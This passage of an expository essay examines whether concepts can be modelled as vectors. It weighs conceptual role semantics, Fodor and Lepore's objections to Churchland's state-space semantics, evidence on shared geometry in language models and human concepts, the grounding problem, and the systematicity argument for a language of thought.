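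The argument depends on the premise that neural computation is not digital. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar defended this premise in 2013, arguing that although a neuron sends separate pulses, these are unlike a string of digits because their rate and timing matter. One can object that the voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, and the chip is digital because its components respond only to whether a voltage counts as high or low. Groups of neurons might likewise settle into a limited number of stable patterns, and other brain areas might respond only to which pattern a group is in. Ruling this out requires evidence about how one area responds to another, which is mostly missing for concepts.

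Piccinini argues that human brains have a language of thought, though a Nonclassical one that is closely tied to natural language and may cover only part of thinking. On his account, some of its neural representations mirror the structure of sentences, and the computations on them depend partly on that structure. So even if he is right, his conclusion does not support the idea that concepts are vectors without grammatical structure. He does not offer a detailed model of how neurons would carry out these computations.

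## What gives a vector its meaning

Neither a pattern of firing neurons nor a word embedding comes with a label for the thing it represents. We read (4, 8) as a tiger only because we agreed beforehand that the first number stands for size and the second for fierceness. Rotating the space can make each number a mix of size and fierceness while keeping the distances between animals the same. If we replace every pair (*x*, *y*) with (0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, −0.8*x* + 0.6*y*), the cat moves from (1, 2) to (2.2, 0.4), the horse from (6, 2) to (5.2, −3.6) and the tiger from (4, 8) to (8.8, 1.6), but the cat is still 5.0 from the horse and 6.7 from the tiger. If the rotated vectors still represent the same animals, their meaning must come from their relations to one another, from what the system does with them, or from their connection to real animals.

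### Meaning as a role in a system

In conceptual role semantics, meaning lies inside a system of expressions. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defines an expression's meaning as its role in the complete system. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of glass, or sell them online and never print them. People would still recognise them as stamps because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

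Church encoding shows how a system can acquire roles that its builders did not supply. Piantadosi and colleagues explain it with fractions. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a program can store *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and use these rules:

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*)

(*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *bd*)

Adding a half and a third then gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (1×3 + 1×2, 2×3) = (5, 6), which is correct. Nothing in the pair makes the first number the numerator. Another programmer could put the denominator first and add with the rule (*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *bc* + *ad*), so that (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (6, 5). The pair (2, 1) means a half in that program and two in the first one.

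Both programs use the same rule for multiplication, so if a system could only multiply, its workings would not determine whether (2, 1) means two or a half. A role therefore determines a meaning only if it is rich enough to rule out other interpretations.

The distance between vectors doesn't determine their meaning in this example. The pairs (1, 2) and (50, 100) stand for the same fraction but are 110 apart, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) are only 1.4 apart and stand for 1/2 and 2. Church encoding therefore supports the weak claim that vectors can represent concepts, but not the claim that geometry explains how concepts behave. Piantadosi and colleagues include both distances and computations in a vector's role, so each needs its own evidence.

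In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore reject the view that a concept's meaning is its role in inference. One of their main objections is that this view has difficulty with phrases. People infer that a rattling snake is dangerous, so this inference is part of the role of "rattling snake", but it does not follow from the meanings of "rattling" and "snake". A defender can reply that only inferences true by definition belong to a meaning, but Fodor and Lepore deny that anyone can separate those from ordinary beliefs.

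If every inference counts toward a concept's meaning, two people who disagree about anything give all their concepts slightly different roles, and so share none of them exactly. Many defenders of this view therefore require only that people's meanings be similar, not identical. A vector space seems like a good way to measure that similarity.

### Fodor and Lepore against Churchland

In the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, a concept is a position or region in a space, and two people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar places. He illustrated this with a space of faces, whose dimensions are features such as nose width. His drawing had three dimensions, but he thought the real space had at least twenty.

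Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that we can compare positions in two people's semantic spaces only along dimensions the spaces share. Suppose you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara that mine lacks. The theory does not specify how many such differences would make our concepts of Nebraska dissimilar. People may also weight the same dimension differently. One person may think that being well read matters for philosophers but hardly matters for engineers, while another thinks the reverse.

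A theory must also explain what makes a dimension stand for, say, redness in both minds. If redness gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, it needs a position in some further space, and the dimensions of that space need meanings too. Churchland answered that the dimension gets its meaning from the red things that cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore then ask why the concept DOG could not get its meaning the same way, from the dogs that cause it, without any space.

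They also doubt that similarity could replace sameness of meaning even if someone could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if Nixon were in that state, "Nixon is dead" would still be false. A defender of a geometric theory can answer that concepts are regions with borders, and that the border around "dead" excludes the coma, however close it is. That answer is fair, but it means that closeness alone does not determine what a concept applies to.

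In 1998 Churchland replied that Laakso and Cottrell had met the challenge. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell 1998) proposed comparing networks by the distances between patterns of activity within each network, so their axes need not match or be equal in number. The method is an early relative of representational similarity analysis. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same classification task with different input codings and different numbers of hidden units (the units between input and output), and the networks developed similar patterns of distance.

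Fodor and Lepore answered that this solved a different problem. Each axis of a neural space is the activity of one unit, while each axis of a semantic space is a property such as hardness. Showing that brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states does not show that those states have similar contents. In their counterexample, two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of rocks match perfectly on the shared dimensions but are surely different.

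Comparing positions on the shared axes fails in this example, but comparing distances works well. Suppose the first person describes things only by hardness and weight, placing a rock at (8, 8), a brick at (8, 7) and a turtle at (5, 4). The second person uses the same values and adds animacy, scoring the brick 0 and the turtle 7.

| Pair | First person | Second person, rock's animacy 0 | Second person, rock's animacy 9 |
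|---|---|---|---|
| rock and brick | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| brick and turtle | 4.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| rock and turtle | 5.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

The extra dimension leaves the order of the distances unchanged if the second person has ordinary views about rocks, but reverses it if that person thinks rocks are alive. So one can define similarity between minds with different dimensions, and here the result agrees with Fodor and Lepore's own judgment. The same method suggests that one belief about Guadalajara makes little difference, because it barely changes how Nebraska compares with hundreds of other places.

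The comparison still depends on knowing which point in one system corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they chose the inputs. They did not learn from the distances which input produced which pattern, so the comparison does not answer Fodor and Lepore's question about what gives the dimensions their content.

Two systems can also have matching distances for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who compare brains with artificial networks by their distances can draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism. If every animal photograph in an experiment has a green background, for example, a system that responds to shape and one that responds to colour may both separate the animals from everything else.

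Conversely, networks that behave identically can have different distances between their vectors. Suppose one network stores (*a*, *b*) and outputs *a* + *b*, while another stores (10*a*, *b*) and divides the first number by ten before adding the second. Their outputs are always the same, but a change in *a* moves the second network's vector ten times as far. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse how function and representation can separate in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, suggest that a measure of similarity should ignore any change that leaves a model's output probabilities the same. This is a serious limit on Churchland's reply for a theory that identifies meaning with role, because a vector's role includes what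 later computations do with it.

### Do language models share a geometry?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader version of Laakso and Cottrell's finding. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a single ideal one. They argue that texts and images are records of the same world, so any model that predicts them well enough should learn the same underlying structure.

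Testing this requires a measure of similarity. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature on such measures as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, subtracts the average vector from each model's vectors, takes the dot product of every pair of items within each model, and calculates the cosine between the two resulting tables.

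Chance can produce high scores on this measure. Suppose two models assign random 4,000-dimensional vectors to the same 100 items. The vectors within each model are nearly orthogonal, so each model's table has large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. The two tables have a similarity of about 0.98 even though the models have nothing in common. One remedy is to leave out the diagonal. In a 2026 critique that proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, Fabian Gröger and colleagues used another remedy. They shuffled the items many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced.

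*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) applies both corrections to 23 language models from six families. The researchers put about 300 words into phrases such as "Thinking of the following concept" and compared layers at the same relative depth. For most pairs of models, the uncalibrated score stayed above 0.7 in nearly all layers. The models agreed much less when the researchers mixed up the contexts, and less with word2vec and GloVe than with one another. Word co-occurrence counts therefore do not explain all of the agreement.

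They also measured how context moves a word's vector, by subtracting the vector in the neutral phrase from the vector in a phrase about one aspect of the concept, such as its sensory properties. Words moved in different directions, and across about 1,000 words the direction that explained the most variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of it. Concrete words tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours tended to move less, although both correlations were modest (between 0.2 and 0.4 in size).

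Different models partly share these movements. If "violin" moves much as "trumpet" does in one model, one can predict the movement of "violin" in a second model from the movement of "trumpet" there. Hu and colleagues made such predictions from Qwen2.5-7B to three models from other families. Their predictions were consistently better than predictions made with shuffled weights, which were close to useless. This extends the comparison of distances to cover how concepts move as well as where they are, again without matching any axes.

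One result fits the Platonic hypothesis well. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to be more similar to the strongest model in the set (correlation 0.78), while model size had no reliable relation to that similarity (0.31). But the models are not independent. All of them learned mainly from large, overlapping collections of web text, and the three Ministral models are compressed versions of a larger model also in the study. The models may agree because they share training data, whether or not that data describes the world correctly. A stronger test would compare models that learned from separate sources.

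### How much people share their concepts

A language model learns from millions of authors, so agreement between models does not show that individual people agree. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant judged 36 pairs against a single animal or American politician, and answered every question twice. The two answers matched 88 per cent of the time, so few people were guessing.

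A program then grouped people who gave similar answers, adding groups only when the data justified them. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The researchers then used a method from ecology, which estimates how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that common nouns each have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. Two random people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for a politician. Yet participants typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

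In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

They also report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and fell to 33 per cent for some words, but these figures are harder to interpret. They cannot be simple rates of agreement, because on a question with two answers, random pairs of people agree at least half the time. If 70 per cent of people choose one answer, random pairs agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

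The groups may not correspond to different concepts, either. A penguin is more like a chicken if feathers matter most, and more like a whale if swimming does. Two people could have the same points in the same space but group them differently because they weight the dimensions differently. This is Fodor and Lepore's problem of weights, and similarity judgments alone cannot resolve it.

The personal definitions that Durstewitz and Buehler collected from 125 people give a more continuous measure. For each of nine concepts, they calculated the dissimilarity between every two people's definitions as (1 − cosine)/2, and they defined sharedness as 1 minus the expected dissimilarity. Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", which correspond to cosines of 0.57 and 0.69. Two people's definitions of "plant" were less alike, on average, than a definition of "rose" and a definition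 of "flower", whose average cosine was 0.60. That may reflect how many things people can say about plants in 150 characters more than any disagreement about what plants are.

They also estimated idiosyncrasy, the share of variation in dissimilarity that comes from particular people being far from everyone else, at between 65 and 73 per cent. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as support for stable personal concepts, but each participant defined each concept only once, and someone who happened to choose unusual words that day would also be far from everyone else. Asking the same people again some weeks later would distinguish between the two explanations.

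The personal part seems small, because another participant's definition predicted a person's typicality judgments almost as well as the person's own did (60.6 per cent correct, compared with 63 per cent). So people's concepts overlap measurably, as Churchland needed, but we cannot tell from the measurements how much overlap counts as having the same concept.

### From matching structure to reference

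Two systems can have the same structure without either referring to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made this point with an imaginary octopus that listens in on a conversation between two people on land. It learns to use their words correctly, including "coconut", but has never encountered the things they talk about. If it had to find a coconut, nothing it had learned would help. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot acquire meanings.

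Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is only one, optional part of meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and nothing could be a perpetual motion machine, yet people understand both terms. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used them for centuries without knowing this. Similarly, people had a concept of water before they learned that it was H₂O. Because people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, a model could infer many conceptual roles from that text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

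These examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but not that a whole system could do without reference. An "aphid-sized accordion" may not exist, but the phrase is built from words for things that exist. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. So the disagreement is partly about whether to call the part it does have "meaning".

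The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy made a longer list of what language models lacked. As Piantadosi and Hill summarise it, the list includes reference, inference, more reliable composition, more structure, more consistent abstract reasoning, and knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. A better geometry might help with inference and structure, but reference requires a connection to something outside the vector space.

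Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the missing connection between vectors and the world the vector grounding problem. They argue that solving it depends on the causal history of a model's internal states, which must carry information about things in the world and have been kept by training for that reason. On their view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Paris causes people to write about Paris, so a model trained on text has an indirect causal link to the city. Plain next-word prediction rewards a model for matching the text even when the text is false, so the case for grounding is stronger for models that people have also trained to give accurate answers. Whether this causal history is enough to give a vector meaning depends on a theory of reference that many philosophers dispute.

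Text contains a surprising amount of perceptual structure. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered the main geometry of colour space. Raja Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours and pairs of sounds are. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. A model can learn from what people write that orange is between red and yellow, without seeing any of them.

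The circle of months shows why the distances between points are not enough to establish what each point refers to. If the twelve months were equally spaced, the circle could be rotated to any of 12 positions, flipped or unflipped, and every distance would stay the same. That gives 24 ways to match the points to the months, and the distances can't determine which is correct. Matching one point to January leaves two possibilities, and matching a second to February leaves one, which identifies the other ten months.

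Experiments suggest that a few examples can also be enough for real models. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples of how words relate to a real domain to align the rest of their structure with it. Less regular structures may need no examples at all. In 2017, Guillaume Lample and colleagues translated between languages by aligning two sets of word vectors without a dictionary. But that method matches words only with other words, so both sets could still lack any connection to the world.

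This gives Churchland a better answer to the objection that dogs could give DOG its meaning directly, without any space. A few concepts may get their content from direct contact with things, and other concepts can then get much of theirs from their positions relative to those few. This would explain how someone who has never been to Nebraska can still think about it. Geometry would help determine what concepts refer to, provided that something else links the first few to things.

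## The objection from compositional thought

A thought is more than a collection of concepts, even if a few links to the world can settle what a whole space of concepts refers to. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts but are different thoughts, and anyone who can have one can have the other. Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used facts like this to make the best-known objection to the vector view. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units.

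### The argument against networks

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Thought is productive, meaning that apart from limits of memory and time there is no end to the thoughts a person can have. It is also systematic, so that whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain both facts, because a complex symbol contains simpler symbols as parts and the system's operations respond to the arrangement of those parts.
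3. If a network's representations lack such parts, nothing about the network explains why thought is productive and systematic.
4. If its representations have such parts and its operations respond to their arrangement, the network implements a symbol system. It then describes the machinery that runs thought, much as a circuit diagram describes the machinery that runs a program.
5. Networks are therefore no alternative to symbols as a theory of thought.

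Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A symbol machine needs one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, however long P and Q are. A simple network might instead have one node for "A and B", with a connection that activates another node for "A". The label on the first node contains the letter A, but the node itself does not contain the other node, and the network would behave the same under any labels. "A and B and C" needs its own node and connection, which a designer could leave out. A designer could even build a network that draws such inferences only from premises it learned on a particular day, but no person's mind works that way.

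Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that one could easily build a network that has a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". But they ask what mechanism ensures that every mind has both. A theory of gravity that allowed orbits of any shape would be compatible with elliptical orbits without explaining them. Similarly, showing that a network *can* be systematic does not explain why every mind is.

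Fodor and Pylyshyn put less weight on productivity because connectionists disputed it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had pointed out that people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. Pencil and paper help with the harder sentences, which suggests that the difficulty comes from limited memory rather than grammar. A symbol machine can get more memory without a change to its program, whereas adding units to a 1980s network changed the network itself. Transformers weaken this contrast because the same trained weights can process short and long texts.

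The case for systematicity doesn't depend on language being infinite. Someone who learns a foreign language from a phrase book can know one sentence without knowing closely related ones, but native speakers don't know their language this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected animals to be systematic. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

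Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity, however. Suppose an entirely symbolic grammar has one class of nouns for subjects, which includes "John", and another for objects, which includes "the girl". It produces "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn assume a single class for both positions. They cite Steven Pinker's evidence that children never treat the two positions as taking different kinds of phrase, but a theory has to explain that too. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued on similar grounds that both symbolic and connectionist theories need an extra assumption. The symbolic side has the more natural one, since a grammar with one class of nouns is simpler than a grammar with two, and a learner that prefers simple grammars would become systematic without further help. A connectionist needs a comparable reason why learning would make a network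 systematic.

### Adding vectors and labelling roles

The simplest way to make a sentence vector is to add the vectors of its words. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "chase" (0, 3) and "dogs" (4, 1). Then

cats + chase + dogs = (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (4, 1) = (6, 5)

dogs + chase + cats = (4, 1) + (0, 3) + (2, 1) = (6, 5)

The two sentences have the same vector, so their cosine similarity is 1 and no later step can tell them apart. Averaging has the same defect, because it only divides both sums by three.

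Placing the word vectors end to end preserves the order. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (4, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.87. But "cats" takes up the first two numbers in one sentence and the last two in the other. If a network has separate weights for each position, what it learns about cats as chasers doesn't help it handle cats being chased. This code can represent both thoughts, but it doesn't explain why a mind that understands one should understand the other. A transformer reduces the problem by using the same weights at every position.

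Geoffrey Hinton and other connectionists considered features that combine a thing with its role. The thought that John loves Mary would then be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent acts and the patient undergoes the action. This set differs from the one for "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn show that the scheme fails for two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both give the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}.

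More specific features, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would separate these two. But with 5,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, the simplest sentences would need 5,000 × 1,000 × 5,000 = 25 billion features, compared with 6,000 words. The scheme also makes systematicity hard to explain. If John-agent and John-patient are separate axes, they are at right angles, so John-agent is no more similar to John-patient than to "has a handle".

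The scheme lacks binding, a way to link the same vector for John to whichever role he has. Tensor products, which multiply each filler's vector by a vector for its role, became a leading reply. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so the two sides could not be disagreeing mainly about whether structure exists. If they are right, the argument rests on the charge that a structured network merely implements a symbol system.

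Fodor and Pylyshyn have another argument, which applies to any vector that changes with its context. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its vector differs slightly from sentence to sentence, as it does in a transformer, a theorist has to explain why similar vectors are enough to make the inference valid. The explanation can't just be that each relation is transitive (if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C). "Furrier than" is transitive too, but nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

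One answer is that the vectors for "slower than" share a constant component and that inference uses only this component, just as a muscle can respond to the sum of two neurons' activity and ignore their difference. That would make the inference reliable, but it would also mean that the constant component functions much like a symbol.

### Pet fish

Prototypes are hard to combine even when word order is not an issue. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but a very good example of a pet fish. They were testing a rule from fuzzy logic that scores how well something fits a combined category by taking the lower of its scores for the two separate categories. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, which is far too low.

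Distances work somewhat better. Suppose we score animals from 0 to 10 for how much they live in water and how much they live in people's homes. The prototype of a pet, which resembles a dog, is at (0, 10), and the prototype of a fish, which resembles a trout, is at (10, 0). A guppy at (10, 10) is 10 away from both but only 7.1 from their average, (5, 5), so averaging correctly makes it a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. But a duck that splits its time between a pond and a house would be at (5, 5), so averaging also makes it a perfect example of a pet fish, even though it isn't a fish.

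The psychologist James Hampton developed a reply in the 1980s. He proposed that people combine two concepts by pooling their features and weighting them by importance. They keep any feature that either concept requires and drop any that either rules out. Fish have to live in water and pets have to live with people, so the combined prototype is at (10, 10), where the guppy is. Hampton also found that people put some things in a combined category but not in one of its parts. Some deny that chess is a sport but accept that it is a sport that is also a game. This would be impossible if the combined category were the overlap of two sets, but it can happen if people pool features, because chess's game-like features can make up for the sporting features it lacks.

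The drawback is that the two prototypes no longer determine the result by themselves. People also need to know which features are essential and which conflict, and many expect pet fish to live in bowls, although neither pets nor fish in general do. This is the same objection that Fodor and Lepore raised about rattling snakes. Defenders can reply that composition supplies a first guess, which people correct from memory if they have encountered the thing before.

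Unfamiliar combinations test that answer. Andrew Connolly and colleagues found in 2007 that people rate "ravens are black" as more likely to be true than "jungle ravens are black". They took this as evidence against prototypes, since a combined prototype ought to inherit the colour. Hampton and Martin Jönsson repeated the experiment and asked people for their reasons (Hampton 2015, *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*). Some assumed that nobody would mention the jungle unless it mattered, and others imagined that jungle ravens might need camouflage. Hampton and Jönsson concluded that people usually give the combined concept the features of the simpler one, and have a reason when they don't.

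### "Not", "no" and "every"

Logical words are harder for a geometric theory than words like "pet" and "fish" because they don't describe a kind of thing with typical examples. If "not" had a fixed vector **n** that we added to whatever it applies to, "not happy" would be happy + **n**. "Not not happy" would then be happy + 2**n**, which equals "happy" only if **n** is zero, and then "not" would have no effect.

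Reversing the sign of a vector handles double negation, since reversing it twice restores the original. But it makes "not a cat" a single point opposite "cat", even though dogs, teapots and prime numbers are all things that are not cats. Treating concepts as regions is more promising, because "not a cat" can be everything outside the region for cats. That outside region is rarely convex, however. Red and yellow are both not orange, and orange lies between them, so the average of things that are not orange may well be orange.

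Sums of word vectors also give a negative too little weight. Suppose every word in a sentence has a vector of the same length and all the vectors are at right angles. If a sentence has *m* words, adding "no" or "not" produces a sentence whose cosine similarity to the original is

√(*m* / (*m* + 1))

If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, and those vectors are equal in length and at right angles to each other, adding a word such as "not" changes the sum less in longer sentences. The cosine similarity between the old and new sums is 0.82 for a two-word sentence and 0.98 for a twenty-word one, although the extra word can make a true sentence false. In vectors learned from text, opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also tend to be close together because they occur near the same words.

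"Every" is difficult to capture with an average because a single exception makes the claim false. Suppose 99 of 100 ravens are black and one is white, and we score black as 1 and white as 0. The average is 0.99, and with one white raven in 10,000 it is 0.9999. A prototype is useful because it ignores rare exceptions, but "every raven is black" is false in both cases. Word order also matters. "Every dog chases some cat" and "some dog chases every cat" contain the same words, so adding up their word vectors gives the same result. But if Rex chases only Tom, and Fido chases only Felix, the first sentence is true of these four animals and the second is false.

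People have trouble with "every" and "all" as well. When Jönsson and Hampton added "all" to their sentences, participants still rated "all ravens are black" as more likely than "all jungle ravens are black". The first cannot be more likely, because any jungle raven that isn't black would make both sentences false. Hampton also cites experiments by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" despite reminders that male ducks lay none. People who judge a whole category by its typical members would be expected to make these mistakes, so a prototype model may describe quick judgments better than logic does. But the model does not explain how anyone recognizes that a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black".

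### Six properties of a language of thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mostly on everyday observations. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) defend the language of thought with experimental evidence. They describe this language as a cluster of six properties and grant that the mind may also contain images, associations and structures like deep neural networks.

| Property | What it means |
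|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A complex representation has separable parts |
| Role-filler independence | The same part can fill different roles |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part attributes a property to what another part picks out |
| Logical operators | Some parts work like "not", "and" or "or" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Many different inferences can use the representation |
| Abstract conceptual content | A representation can stand for a category without details of how its members look |

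*The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, the same researchers' reply to their critics, counts parts as discrete constituents only if they combine into a larger representation and remain separate inside it. Two separate representations do not meet this standard on their own, and neither do tensor products, which blend the parts.

Their evidence for role-filler independence comes from memory for objects. People remembering several objects sometimes attach a feature to the wrong one. They may swap two colours, or remember that one book was open and another closed but confuse which was which. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues distinguish these swaps from early visual errors, in which the visual system joins a shape to the wrong colour before it has represented the whole object. Swaps in memory happen after that step, which suggests that the colour or the openness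 remains a separate part that can move from one object to another. However, a vector code that binds features only loosely to objects could also produce swaps, so these errors are better evidence for separable features than for symbols.

In 2018, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues tested whether infants can reason with logical operators. The infants saw two objects with identical tops, such as a dinosaur and a flower. Both went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top showed. When the dinosaur then appeared from behind the screen, an infant could infer that the cup held the flower, by the rule "A or B; not A; therefore B". Even 12-month-olds looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, and their pupils widened when the inference became possible.

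The developmental psychologist Susan Carey offers a simpler explanation, that infants match each object they are tracking to one thing they see, without any concept of "or". Adults, who can reason by elimination, show the same pupil response. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that adults might use both methods, so the pupil response alone does not show which one infants use.

Older children sometimes do worse. In one task, an experimenter hides one prize in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. A child allowed only one choice should take the single cup, but children as old as three do so only about half the time. Carey suggests that they imagine one possible location for the second prize and treat it as a fact. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues blame the demands on memory and attention, and cite a 2023 experiment by Sofia Alderete and Fei Xu that used two transparent gumball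 machines. One machine might release the gumball a child wanted, and the other was certain to. Three-year-olds chose the certain one about 90 per cent of the time. The result supports the idea that the cup task was too demanding, though seeing what a machine must release may not require the same reasoning as ruling out a cup.

Evidence for abstract content comes from recordings of infants' brain activity. Barbara Pomiechowska and Teodora Gliga (2021) showed 12-month-olds examples of two kinds of object they had no names for, such as feathers and guitars, grouped by kind but not labelled. The infants' brains then responded when an object changed into one of the other kind, but not when it changed into another of the same kind. This shows that infants can represent a category without a word for it. A vector space in which guitars are close together and far from feathers could produce the same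 response, so this finding supports symbols less strongly than the evidence for logical operators does.

### How systematic is human thought?

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, notes that some critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that thought has any systematicity to explain, while others said they could not understand the claim that it does. He defends the claim by defining systematicity more carefully. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for exceptions. Vocabulary is not systematic, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", and understanding "kicked" and "bucket" does not help with the idiom "kicked the bucket".

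Another objection is that systematicity may belong to what people think and not to how they think it. *Explainability Through Systematicity* separates the structure in the content of a thought from the pattern of thoughts people can have. The content of "John loves the girl" involves John, the girl and loving, but a mental representation of it need not have three parts, just as a single flag can represent a country with fifty states. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this. They argue from the pattern of thoughts people can have, so their argument depends on how regular that pattern is.

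The psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that human thought is regular enough. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, a commentary on the 2022 paper, he argues that if logical operators underlay most of people's thinking, they would find reasoning by rules much easier than they do. Hampton cites Lupyan's evidence that adults are less willing to count an odd-looking triangle as a triangle, although any closed figure with three straight sides is one.

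Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that many of these errors come from how people form and store beliefs rather than from the beliefs' format. They add that mental operators need not match those of formal logic. The reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure. They recognise this danger, and say that anyone who blames a failure on performance should name the obstacle and find a task that removes it, as the gumball machines may have done. Another commentary, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), proposes treating the hypothesis as a source of models that are "always wrong, sometimes useful". If thought is only roughly systematic, a network that is also only roughly systematic might be the better model. It would still have to make the same errors as people, such as those with odd triangles, and handle simple reversals correctly.

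### Structure without symbolic computation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma assumes that a network with properly structured representations merely implements a symbol system. Chalmers rejects this assumption because a network can have structured representations without computing over symbols. Even discrete constituents don't require symbolic computation, since a transformer can hold a separate vector for each word in a sentence.

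A network implements an algorithm, in the usual sense, if it carries out the same steps in finer detail and gets the same outputs from the same inputs. Chalmers argues that the most interesting networks do not implement symbolic algorithms in this sense. In 1990 he trained a network to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive version without first extracting the words. He thinks that operations like this, which act on a whole pattern at once, explain much of what networks can do. As evidence he points to the success of deep learning, which he believes no symbolic algorithm could duplicate. That success counts against the symbolic programs people have written so far, but training might lead a network to a symbolic procedure that nobody has thought of.

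The distinction also limits what the recent experiments establish. Chalmers observes that the six properties are almost entirely about representation. To support Fodor's full view, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues would need a seventh property, that the smallest meaningful representations are also the basic units of computation. Chalmers finds little evidence for it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite probabilistic models of reasoning, but these mostly describe the problem the mind solves and leave open how the mind solves it. The experiments are therefore compatible with Piccinini's view, based on evidence about neurons, that the brain has language-like representations without digital computation.

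Chalmers's position does not yet explain systematicity. A network might transform the vector for "cats chase dogs" correctly and fail on "dogs chase cats", even if both vectors have the same structure. Training could prevent this failure, or the encoding scheme could guarantee part of the ability. If one operation can bind any filler to any role, a system that can encode one of these thoughts can encode the other.

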